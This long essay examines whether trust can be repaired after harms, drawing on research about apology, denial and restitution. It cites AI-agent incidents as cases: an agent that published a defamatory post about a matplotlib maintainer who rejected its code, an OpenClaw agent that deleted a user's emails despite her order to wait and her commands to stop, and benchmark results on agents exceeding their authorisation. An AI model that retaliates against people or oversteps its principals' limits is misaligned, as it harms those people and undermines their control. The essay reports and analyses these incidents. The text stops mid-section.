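A relationship can survive a lot of private knowledge. If the client reads the note and the firm never finds out, the client may decide to overlook it, and the next meeting can go as usual. Now suppose a mail log shows the manager that the client opened the message, but the client doesn't know about the log. Both know that the client has read the note, and each can still act as if nothing had happened. They lose that option once the client phones and mentions the note, because the client then knows that the manager knows, the manager knows that the client knows this, and so on without limit.

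The philosopher David Lewis analysed this condition, now called common knowledge, in *Convention* (1969), and the mathematician Robert Aumann formalised it in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Let p be the fact that the client has read the note, and let Ep mean that everyone in the group knows p. Common knowledge of p, written Cp, requires every level:

Cp = Ep ∧ E(Ep) ∧ E(E(Ep)) ∧ …

With the mail log, everyone knows p (Ep). But the client doesn't know that the manager knows p, so it is false that everyone knows that everyone knows p (E(Ep)). The phone call makes Ep, E(Ep) and every higher level true at once.

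The higher levels matter because relationships depend on coordination, in which each party acts partly on how it expects the other to act. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues had participants choose between a safe payment for working alone and a larger one paid only if a partner also chose to work together. Participants took the risk far more often when an announcement made the opportunity common knowledge than when each only had information about what the other knew.

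*The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) applies similar reasoning to hints. Two people can both understand a veiled bribe or proposition and carry on as before, because neither can be sure the other took it that way. A blunt version removes the doubt, and they have to settle what their relationship is. The note about late payment was blunt, and after the client's phone call both sides would have to respond to it. Applying the research to this case is an inference, since the experiment involved strangers playing for money, not clients with a grievance.

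Undoing an action can create common knowledge. Some mail systems notify the recipient when a sender tries to recall a message. A client who had privately decided to ignore the message would then learn that the firm knows about the leak, and might wonder why nobody has called. A correction can also become common knowledge. If an accusation appeared in a public discussion, a correction posted there lets each reader see that the others have had the chance to read it. A private correction to the accused person does nothing for their reputation with anyone else.

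### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer named Shambaugh after he refused its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the maintainers had been struggling with a flood of poor contributions from coding agents. They had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must be involved in any new code.

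An agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to replace one numerical function with a faster one. Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words, accusing him of prejudice and attributing his decision to insecurity about his own value. According to Shambaugh, the post mixed real details of his work with invented ones. As Willison (2026) noted, the agent responded to the refusal with a link to the post, so others following the discussion could see the accusation and know that Shambaugh had received it.

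A second post from the agent on 11 February, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps it took. It measured its code at 13.18 microseconds against 20.63 for the original, a 36% improvement. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where the project develops its code, and found at least seven accepted performance changes, including one with a 25% gain. The agent presented the difference in treatment as hypocrisy. It wrote that publishing the attack "Made it a permanent public record". Its first comment contained a faulty link, so it deleted the comment and posted a new one. The agent was thus able to undo an action technically, and it did so to make the attack easier to find.

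The agent later apologised in the discussion and in a separate post, while continuing to propose code to other projects. The effect on readers' beliefs depends mainly on how many people saw the accusation but neither the apology nor Shambaugh's side, and nobody has counted them.

Shambaugh published his own account within a day or so. In a follow-up, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. These appeared mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his account or the full discussion. His estimate is an impression of the comments he came across, and people who comment may differ from those who only read. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* later reported this as roughly a quarter of the people who commented, which his estimate can't support.

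The reported pattern fits the research on alternative explanations. The agent's blog attributed the refusal to prejudice, while Shambaugh's account explained the same facts differently. He said the maintainers had reserved the task as a first contribution for beginners, and that he had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. However, readers who arrived through the agent's blog may have been more sympathetic to AI contributions from the start, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure how well his explanation worked.

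Shambaugh's view of the damage changed over three posts. In the first, he called the attack "ineffectual", and in one respect it was, since the project never accepted the code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. In the second post, he called the attack effective because it had persuaded readers. In the third, he reported that his counter-narrative had worked "for now". He credited this to hours of writing on the day of the attack and to already knowing what such agents could do, and he doubted that the next thousand targets would be as well prepared.

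He also worried about people who would look him up much later, such as an employer who asks a chatbot to review his job application. When he had several chatbots research the affair, safety filters often ended the conversation. Readers suggested that people had filled the agent's pages with text designed to trigger refusals. If so, some chatbots would find neither the accusation nor the correction, and others might find only one.

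### A news report with invented quotations

On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article on the attack that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record". His blog blocked automated readers, and he guessed that an AI tool had made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica then withdrew the article, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported, and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations.

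Accounts differ slightly on when the site removed the article. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that it came down two days after publication, when the editor-in-chief replaced it with an apologetic note. A reader's comment under Shambaugh's follow-up quotes a staff member who announced on a Friday afternoon that the site had already pulled the story. Since 13 February was a Friday, the site probably removed the article that day and added the note on Sunday.

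Withdrawing the faulty article misled some readers about the part that was true. Although he was the person harmed, Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and mark the specific reason for retracting it. He feared that readers would take a statement that the story "did not meet our standards" to mean that the attack had not happened as reported, and he wrote that some already had.

He still saw the episode as an example of accountability working. The publication issued a correction, the reporter took responsibility, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. When he wrote that, nobody had taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun. The company later fired the reporter.

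### How far the agent acted alone

The operator came forward anonymously several days after the attack and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, in an account Shambaugh reproduced in a fourth post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine, and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog often and to handle replies itself, with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six more days. The operator's apology, quoted by The Decoder, was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

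The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to "be an asshole". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to defeat a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

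Shambaugh, the target of the attack, made careful but subjective estimates of who was behind it: 75% that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, 20% that an operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The account was active around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports autonomy. The research and long posts also came faster than a person could plausibly have produced them, in a style quite unlike the operator's own. But the operator could still have given a short instruction during that time. The operator is unidentified and had reasons to play down any involvement, and the only available records are of what the agent did on GitHub.

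404 Media used the phrase "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had clearly come from humans. Whether a human or an AI wrote the accusation mattered less for Shambaugh's reputation, because readers formed their opinions before anyone knew who had written it.

### What came down and what stayed online

| Item | What happened to it | What remained |
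|---|---|---|
| The attack post | Still online after the agent's apology, according to Shambaugh; another account has it removed later | Long excerpts in Shambaugh's own posts, and by that other account a copy of the text |
| The Ars Technica article | Withdrawn | An archived copy, and an invented quotation that Shambaugh reprinted to disown |
| The agent's GitHub account | Inactive after the operator came forward | Activity data that Shambaugh had collected and offered for download |

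The other account of the attack post is *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, an undated entry on a security company's forum. It reports that the post had come down but that its content was still available elsewhere. In his fourth post, Shambaugh writes that the attack stayed up after the apology, which he takes as a sign that no operator was watching. Both accounts could be right if somebody removed the post later, though the forum entry is weak evidence. Either way, the case is not a clean test of what an undo achieves, because the agent apologised before anybody had removed the accusation.

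The surviving copies also served different purposes. Shambaugh had to repeat the accusation to answer it, and the research on innuendo suggests this did him some harm among people who had not heard it. He asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that there would be a public record of the event. Removing every copy would have kept some new readers from seeing the accusation, but it would also have removed his evidence.

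By the middle of the year, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* was presenting him as an example to learn from. His reputation among its readers may well have been higher than before the attack. But the article also says he came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy", and no retraction by the agent or its operator could have restored that privacy.

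## Failures of competence and failures of integrity

How much an explanation can repair depends on what people think went wrong. Once the draft is back in the folder, the colleague at the design firm may decide that the manager set up the agent badly, in which case she can expect the manager to do better next time. If she decides that the manager knew the agent might delete her work and didn't care, she has much less reason to expect a change.

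A breach of trust is a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty or disregard for accepted principles. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) describes integrity as keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so someone can fall short of it without lying. For example, a manager might openly believe that it's fine to delete anything in a shared folder, a principle their colleague doesn't accept.

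### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

Reeder and Brewer (1979), in *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception*, explained the difference by the range of behaviour that observers expect from people with different traits. A skilled accountant may do good or bad work, depending on effort and circumstances, but an unskilled one can't produce excellent work at will. One excellent tax return is therefore strong evidence of skill, while one bad return is only weak evidence of a lack of skill, because either accountant might have filed it.

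With honesty, by contrast, a single fraud reveals a great deal and an honest tax return reveals little. People expect an honest accountant never to cheat, but they expect a dishonest one to behave honestly often, for example when someone is checking. In Kim and colleagues' examples, people regard a player who hits one home run as a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, and an employee who embezzles once as an embezzler even if she takes nothing more for years.

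Later research supports this account for extreme cases. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. The paper's own four studies found the reverse for milder traits and behaviour. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, bad conduct outweighed good when it was as serious as causing an accident and running away, but not when it was as minor as pushing to the front of a queue. A small lapse of principle may therefore be no harder to recover from than a small mistake.

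### The asymmetry in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. It is easiest to apply with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(act | unreliable) / P(act | reliable)

The fraction on the right compares how likely an unreliable person and a reliable one are to do the act. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

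Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that an accountant is unskilled, or odds of 1/9. A skilled accountant makes an error in 20% of returns and an unskilled one in 60%, so an unskilled accountant is three times as likely to make an error. One error raises the odds to 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a chance of 25%. Skilled accountants get 80% of returns right and unskilled ones 40%, so each correct return halves the odds. Two correct returns after the error bring the odds to 1/12, a chance of about 8%, which is below the original 10%.

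Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the accountant is dishonest. An honest accountant lies on 1% of occasions and a dishonest one on 30%, so a dishonest one is thirty times as likely to lie. One lie raises the odds of dishonesty from 1/9 to 1/9 × 30 = 10/3, a chance of about 77%. Each later honest act reduces the odds only to 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, of their previous value.

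| | Skill | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad trait at the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one failure | 25% | 77% |
| After two good acts | 8% | 62% |
| Good acts needed to return to 10% or below | 2 | 10 |

Supervision slows the recovery of trust even further. If a dishonest accountant behaves well 97% of the time while someone is watching, each honest act under supervision is almost no evidence of honesty, and the observer needs 167 of them instead of ten. Someone who responds to a breach by checking everything is safer, but learns less from the good conduct that follows.

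The result depends on the ratios, so a bad enough mistake can be as damaging as a lie. An error that the unskilled are thirty times more likely to make would also raise the chance to 77%. But if each correct return still halved the odds, five of them would undo that increase. Few people do this arithmetic, and experiments would have to test whether they respond as it predicts.

### One wrong tax return, two accusations

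Kim and colleagues asked students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students read a transcript and watched a video in which a recruiter confronts the applicant with an accusation from her previous workplace that she filed a return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she had allegedly done this because she didn't know the tax codes well enough, and in the other she had allegedly done it on purpose. In both, the recruiter had only hearsay as evidence.

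The applicant then either apologised, accepting responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics at her old firm. The rest of the footage was identical. Participants used seven-point scales to rate her competence and integrity, their willingness to take risks with her, how likely they were to hire her and how much responsibility they would give her.

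A separate pilot with 71 undergraduates measured trust just before the accusation and again just after it, before the applicant had replied. All five ratings fell sharply under both accusations, although neither had been proved. The main study had 200 participants. The table gives average ratings on three of the five measures.

| Accusation | Rating | Before it (pilot) | Just after it (pilot) | After an apology | After a denial |
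|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Lack of knowledge | Integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Lack of knowledge | Hiring | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Intent | Competence | 5.57 | 3.68 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Intent | Integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Intent | Hiring | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Apologising generally worked better when the accusation was ignorance, and denying worked better when it was intent. Kim and colleagues explain this by noting that an apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. People readily believe that someone can learn the tax codes, so the promise outweighs the admission. When the accusation is fraud, they treat the admission as decisive and give the promise little weight.

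The pattern was clear for perceived integrity, hiring and responsibility. The study found no such pattern for perceived competence or for willingness to take risks, the measure closest to trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The evidence for apologising was also weaker than the evidence for denying. An apology for ignorance gained a full point on integrity but only a third of a point on hiring, and made no difference to how much responsibility participants would give her.

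Ratings after either reply were well above those just after the accusation, but generally below those before it. There were exceptions, such as perceived integrity after an apology for ignorance, which matched its starting level. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different people. No group in the main study heard the accusation without a reply, so some of the recovery might have come from watching the rest of the interview. The result supports the weak claim about social irreversibility, since trust did not return on its own. It provides little evidence for or against the strong claim, because a stranger's single reply, moments after an accusation, is a small part of what people can do to repair trust.

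### When the truth comes out

A denial is less attractive if someone later proves it false. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 444 students, who saw the same interviews and then read a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had investigated the applicant and found them either guilty or innocent.

The earlier pattern held for every measure except perceived competence, even though participants now knew the truth. The ruling also made a difference on all five measures, with guilty applicants doing better if they had apologised and innocent ones doing better if they had denied. The average hiring rating for an innocent applicant accused of acting intentionally was 5.67 after a denial but 4.38 after an apology. Apologising for something one did not do can therefore reduce trust even after one is cleared.

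Participants were less willing to hire a guilty applicant accused of intentional fraud if she denied it (2.82) than if she apologized (4.07). Lying barely changed their opinion of her integrity, which was already low (2.72 after a denial and 2.63 after an apology). Kim and colleagues worry that such small penalties give guilty people a reason to deny.

The ratings of guilty applicants are the most relevant to AI agents, because an agent usually leaves a record of what it did and a false denial is easy to expose. They also complicate the idea that integrity violations are nearly impossible to repair. Among guilty applicants who had apologised, those accused of intent scored about two points lower on integrity than those accused of ignorance (2.63 against 4.60). Yet participants were almost as willing to hire them (4.07 against 4.21) and would have given them slightly more responsibility. People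 may be willing to rely on someone again while still thinking badly of them. This is less certain because the guilty ruling reported "evidence of malfeasance" under both accusations, and the word "malfeasance" may have made the ignorant applicant seem dishonest too.

### Saying nothing

Accused organisations often decline to comment. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested this response, which they call reticence, in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. They expected it to fail because people tend to believe an accusation as soon as they understand it, and to drop the belief only if given a reason. A denial gives them a reason when the accusation is of dishonesty, and a promise to improve gives them one when it is of incompetence, but declining to comment gives them no reason in either case.

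The first study used the tax interview with 102 American graduate students. In the second, 241 undergraduates in Singapore were given news reports about a chief executive who asked his staff to take a 10% pay cut. He promised to give up stock worth about a tenth of his own pay, but reportedly received it anyway because his contract didn't allow the company to take it back. In one version he knew this when he made the promise, and in the other he didn't.

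| Study | Violation | Apology | Denial | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Competence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| United States | Integrity | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Singapore | Competence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Singapore | Integrity | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

After a competence violation, reticence led to clearly lower ratings of perceived integrity than an apology in both countries. In Singapore, participants were also less willing to take risks with the executive after reticence (3.03) than after an apology (3.70). After an integrity violation, the Americans gave a reticent applicant a lower integrity rating than one who denied the accusation. In Singapore the difference was too small to be reliable, and willingness to take risks was practically the same for both replies (2.82 and 2.83).

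Silence therefore looks like a poor response to a suspected mistake, even when there is a good reason for it. The executive cited legal constraints, and participants in Singapore rated the legitimacy of his refusal slightly above the midpoint. A firm that says only that it is "looking into" what its agent did might likewise lose the benefit of an apology, although neither study tested software failures.

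### How well the findings replicate

Both of Ferrin and colleagues' studies repeated the 2004 pattern, in which apology suits competence violations and denial suits integrity violations. This is useful support, particularly because the Singapore study used a new scenario in another country, but the same four researchers did all of this work.

*Denial and Empathy* (Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson, 2019) reports a less favourable result from another team. In the experiment, 240 students imagined confronting a boss whose misconduct had cost them a promotion or cost the whole department its bonuses. Denial had no overall advantage over apology in restoring trust. It did better when the boss showed understanding of the employee's anger, and worse on perceived integrity when he didn't. In the lost-promotion scenario, a cold denial scored 1.31 out of seven for integrity and a sympathetic one 3.00.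 The participants were victims of the misconduct in the scenario, whereas the mock employers in the tax study had lost nothing. This difference plausibly explains the different result, and it makes the participants' position closer to that of a colleague who has lost a file. All the violations concerned integrity, so the experiment could not test responses to failures of competence.

Gao and Yan (2022), in *Verbal or Written?*, adapted the tax interview for 499 students in China and compared written and spoken apologies. The written apology repaired trust better after an integrity violation, and the spoken one after a competence violation. However, participants only read about the apologies, including the spoken one, and the study did not include a denial for comparison.

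The evidence therefore supports the distinction between the two violations better than it supports any advice to deny. *Is Trust for Sale?*, which tests whether restitution also works differently for the two, warns that denials are very risky if the truth emerges later. An honest principal whose agent did the damage cannot deny the act, but can truthfully deny having intended it.

### When an agent's error looks like disregard

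The experimenters told their participants whether a failure came from ignorance or intent. Someone harmed by an AI agent has to work this out from the circumstances. People may not credit machines with integrity at all, but they can still ask whether an agent respected the limits somebody had set. Breaking an explicit instruction, exceeding its permission or working around a restriction seems likely to suggest that it did not.

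The deletion at the design firm looks different depending on what the manager did beforehand, even though restoring one snapshot reverses the damage in every case. If the manager only asked the agent to tidy the folder, the deletion looks like a poor guess about which files were duplicates. If the manager also wrote that the agent must not delete anything without asking, the same deletion looks like disregard, because the colleague can no longer suppose that nobody thought to mention it. If the manager removed the agent's permission to delete files and the agent replaced the contents of the draft with a blank page, this probably looks worst, because getting around a block takes some ability and so is hard to see as clumsiness.

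Agents exceed their permission fairly often in tests designed to provoke this. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on tasks based on real cases. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the model did something the user had not authorised. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes one of the real cases. An agent had permission to consult a developer forum about a programming error, but it posted a reply there under the user's name and included sensitive code. Somebody could delete the post, but its readers would reasonably have thought the user had written it.

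The benchmark results also suggest why observers might doubt an innocent explanation. Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a principal often can't blame an attacker. According to SmarterArticles, how often they did so was also unrelated to how well they completed their tasks. An observer who has seen an agent do difficult work may struggle to believe it couldn't follow a simple limit.

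That inference can be wrong, because working out where one's authority ends is a separate skill, and an agent that writes excellent code may still be bad at it. The benchmark recorded what agents did and had no affected people to interview, so it can't show how people would have explained the failures. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the principal before finishing and in 21.6% when they didn't, but the two groups of runs may have differed from the start.

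### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails after its user, Summer Yue, had told it to wait for her approval. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She had been using OpenClaw, the free software that also ran MJ Rathbun, to sort a small test inbox for several weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

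Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post about what happened next and described the screenshots. The agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk, and one of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option". At six in the evening Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, but the commands continued. She couldn't halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut it down.

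Yue attributed this to a process called compaction. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

On that account, the agent failed in competence, because the text it was working from no longer contained the rule when it deleted the emails. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the software is documented to summarise older conversation, and other users had reported losing days of context this way. Its creator had also said the tool was unfinished. Yue called the episode her own "rookie mistake", because weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. That success was evidence about small inboxes, where the conversation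 may never have grown long enough for compaction to matter.

There is also a good case for calling it disregard. Compaction can explain why the agent didn't wait for approval, but it doesn't easily explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop in three new messages. The software might have held those messages back until the running task finished, but Yue's posts don't establish this. She wasn't certain of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one.

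The agent's own account also suggests that it disregarded Yue's order to wait, but this is weak evidence. In the exchange that The Daily Star quotes, Yue asked if it recalled the order. The agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", then apologised and said it had saved the rule to its memory. A human assistant who said this would be confessing to an integrity violation. Yue's question had just restated the rule, though, so a model could produce the same reply whether or not the rule had been in its working text an hour earlier.

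If compaction was the cause, the agent apologised for the wrong thing. It described a lost instruction as a deliberate breach, the kind of violation for which apologies helped least in the tax study. An accurate reply would have said that the instruction might have dropped out of the summary and that the agent could not tell from memory whether it had, which would have given Yue a fault to fix. Compaction best explains the first deletions, but the cause of the rest of the episode is uncertain because the agent also failed to act on messages.

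### The observer's explanation and the technical cause

Trust depends on the explanation people accept, which can differ from the technical cause. In the tax study, the return was equally wrong under both accusations, and only the stated reason changed. Someone who reads that an agent "ignored" an order may trust it less than someone who reads that the order was lost, even though both read about the same deletion.

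Public accounts of Yue's inbox mixed the two explanations. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary, states that the agent "malfunctioned by ignoring a critical safety rule". "Malfunctioned" suggests a defect, while "ignoring" and the title's "rogue" suggest defiance. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue's post had close to ten million views by early March, and quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told a technology conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Crawford's concern was whether people can safely delegate to such systems at all. Few people who heard the story would have looked into how compaction works, and nobody measured which explanation they believed.

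A credible technical explanation can change what an observer should conclude from a broken instruction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that an agent is the kind that overrides instructions. That kind breaks an explicit instruction in 30% of jobs, and a better agent does so in 1%, so one breach raises the chance to 77%, as the lie did. The observer then learns that the software loses instructions in one long job out of five, whichever kind of agent it is running. The better agent will therefore break the instruction in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% of jobs, and the worse one in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 44%. The breach is now only about twice as likely from the worse agent, so it raises the chance from 10% to only 19%.

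But the same explanation gives the observer a new reason for caution. Software that loses one instruction in five is unfit to manage an important inbox unsupervised, whatever the agent's disposition. The explanation turns an apparent violation of integrity into one of competence, and trust will recover only if someone fixes the fault or works around it. A user might work around it by withholding permission to delete until she has approved a list of messages, so that the limit no longer depends on the agent's summary.

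The explanation can also shift the charge of disregard to a person. Crawford used the phrase "accountability laundering" to describe companies that answer complaints by blaming the algorithm. If a company sold software as dependable while knowing that it lost instructions, customers may well think the company violated their trust by acting without integrity. The same applies to the manager at the design firm. The first time an agent loses an instruction and deletes a colleague's draft, the manager can honestly say that nobody expected it. If the manager changes nothing and it happens again, the technical cause will be the same, but the colleague will have good reason to accuse the manager of disregard.

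## Does making good the loss restore trust?

Restitution means making good a person's loss, with money or otherwise. It is the closest thing people have to a rollback, because repaying a victim's $100 loss leaves them as rich as before. Experiments on restitution therefore give some idea of how much trust a complete undo could restore.

### A loss of $100, repaid or not

In the first of two experiments in *Is Trust for Sale?*, 141 Americans recruited online read about Person A, who had cost Person B $100 through either a lack of skill or insincere behaviour. A then repaid nothing, $100 or $150. The researchers excluded 14 participants who failed check questions. The other 127 rated their trust in A from 1 to 7 on six statements.

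| Reason for the loss | Nothing repaid | $100 repaid | $150 repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | 2.95 | 5.03 | 5.42 |
| Insincerity | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.84 |

When A had lacked skill, repaying the exact loss raised trust by about two points, and the extra $50 made no reliable difference. When A had been insincere, neither repayment reliably raised trust. The averages still rose by about half a point, and with only about twenty people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest gain.

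The wording of the statements may have exaggerated the contrast. Two of the six were about whether A would deceive or lie to others for gain. Anyone who had just read that A was insincere would probably agree that A would, however much A had repaid. The experiment also didn't measure trust in A before the loss, so a rating of 5.03 can't show whether repayment restored trust completely or only most of the way.

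The second experiment measured a choice instead of an opinion. At Ghent University, 137 psychology students watched Player A, a computer program presented as a classmate, solve mathematical puzzles for money. A first earned money for itself and then for Player B, who was doing the same for A. In the competence version, A solved only a few puzzles in both stages. In the integrity version, A solved every puzzle for itself but only a few for B. In both versions, B received €3 less than B had earned for A, and A blamed "poor skill at this type of task". The students could see that this was true in the competence version and a lie in the integrity version.

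A then gave B nothing, €3 or €9, and each student chose A or B as a partner for another task that needed no mathematics. After the competence violation, repaying the exact €3 multiplied the odds of choosing A by about five, and paying €9 multiplied them by about fourteen. For example, if 20% of students would have chosen A with nothing repaid, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to about 55%. After the lie, repaying €3 left the odds unchanged, and paying €9 raised them by only 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

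The evidence that repayment works differently for the two kinds of violation was statistically clear for the €9 overpayment (p = 0.019) but not for the exact repayment of €3 (p = 0.083), which is the one that resembles a rollback. Overpayment may still help after a competence violation. Paying €9 nearly tripled the odds compared with €3, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be nil or very large. Some students may also have picked B because B had worked well, without distrusting A.

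All the participants in both experiments were bystanders, and all the losses were financial. According to the paper, repayment is likely to do less to restore trust when the loss isn't money. At the design firm, the client has lost some dignity and some confidence in the firm's discretion, and it's hard to say what sum would equal that.

### Deliberate breaches that repayment helped to repair

Two other research teams found that repayment helped even after deliberate wrongdoing. *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains a little by cheating but both lose heavily if both cheat. In each round, players earned 3.6 points each if both cooperated and 0.03 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 4 and the other player earned nothing. More points meant a better chance of winning $10.

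Each student's partner was a program that cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds and then cheated. It sent a message that either blamed a mistake by the experimenter or admitted to "trying to do a little better for myself". After more uncooperative rounds, it apologised and proposed a return to cooperation. Some versions offered nothing else, while others offered to let the student take the full 4 points in one round or in two.

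The experimenter then announced five final rounds, in which game theory predicts that selfish players will never cooperate. Students who had received only words cooperated in an average of 2.16 of the five rounds. Those offered one free round cooperated in 3.50, and those offered two cooperated in 3.32, so the larger offer was no better. Overall, students cooperated about as much after an admission of selfishness as after a denial.

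These offers were much smaller than the loss. On average, the students had earned no points in four rounds and almost none in two more. They lost about 21 points compared with steady cooperation, and the larger offer gave them eight. Bottom and colleagues concluded that the payment worked mainly as a signal of commitment.

A later group of students could choose their compensation. Their partner asked, "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" They typically asked for less than they had lost, and they cooperated more than any other group, in 3.85 of the five rounds on average. When the partner had asked an earlier group, "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", many students asked for nothing. Those students cooperated in only 1.15 rounds on average, perhaps because the wording left them to work out how their partner should make amends.

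Desmet found in a 2011 doctoral thesis, *In Money we Trust?*, that repayment helped restore trust even after a lie. In one experiment, 132 people at a Dutch university imagined a co-worker who had 20 units of research money to share and gave them only five. In one version, the co-worker also claimed to have received just ten. After a complaint, the co-worker handed over another four, five or six units, which left the victim with slightly less than half, exactly half or slightly more. Trust rose after every payment, with or without the lie, and the average across all groups went from 1.74 to 3.04 on a seven-point scale.

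The experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with *Is Trust for Sale?*. Desmet measured the same people before and after the payment, which makes small gains easier to detect. The experiment had no group that received nothing, so some of the increase may have come from the co-worker's willingness to respond to the complaint. Bottom and colleagues compared repayment with an apology, and they measured cooperation, which a player can resume out of self-interest while still thinking badly of the partner. Bottom's students also had more rounds to play with the partner who had cheated them, whereas the bystanders in Ghent had nothing to gain by giving A another chance.

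The conflict shrinks further because repayment after deliberate wrongdoing can increase trust without fully restoring it. In a separate pilot by Desmet, trust in another player was 3.69 before any unfair division, so the repaid victims' 3.04 was probably still below where they would have started.

The studies also disagree about overpayment. Desmet found that when the co-worker had made a low offer without lying, trust rose by 2.26 points after an overpayment and by 1.21 after exact repayment. When the co-worker had lied, overpayment had no advantage (1.35 against 1.82). The published article on these experiments, *In money we trust?* (2011), adds that the effect depends on whether victims perceive bad intent, not on deception as such. This may explain why *Is Trust for Sale?* found no benefit. Its readers already knew why A had caused the loss, whereas Desmet's victims had to guess the co-worker's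 motive, and generosity gave them some evidence of it. Research on overpayment is still limited; *More Money, More Trust?* notes that earlier experiments had mostly tested repayments no larger than the loss.

### Trust after a false promise

People can also regain trust by behaving well for a while, whether or not they repay anything. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested this in *Promises and lies* with 262 participants in a seven-round game. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to an unseen partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. Passing therefore meant accepting a risk in the hope that the partner would behave well, which is close to the definition of trust used here.

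The experimenters controlled the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the last five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they had kept their money.

The groups differed only in the messages they received. Half the participants received false assurances before the first two rounds, such as "I'll really return $12 this time". Before the third round, participants received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both or neither. The apology expressed regret for taking so much but offered no explanation or repayment.

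The table shows how often participants passed, calculated from the partner's average earnings of $9 per pass. The projected figures are the levels at which the paper's statistical model predicts passing would settle. The last two columns give participants' final ratings of the partner, out of seven.

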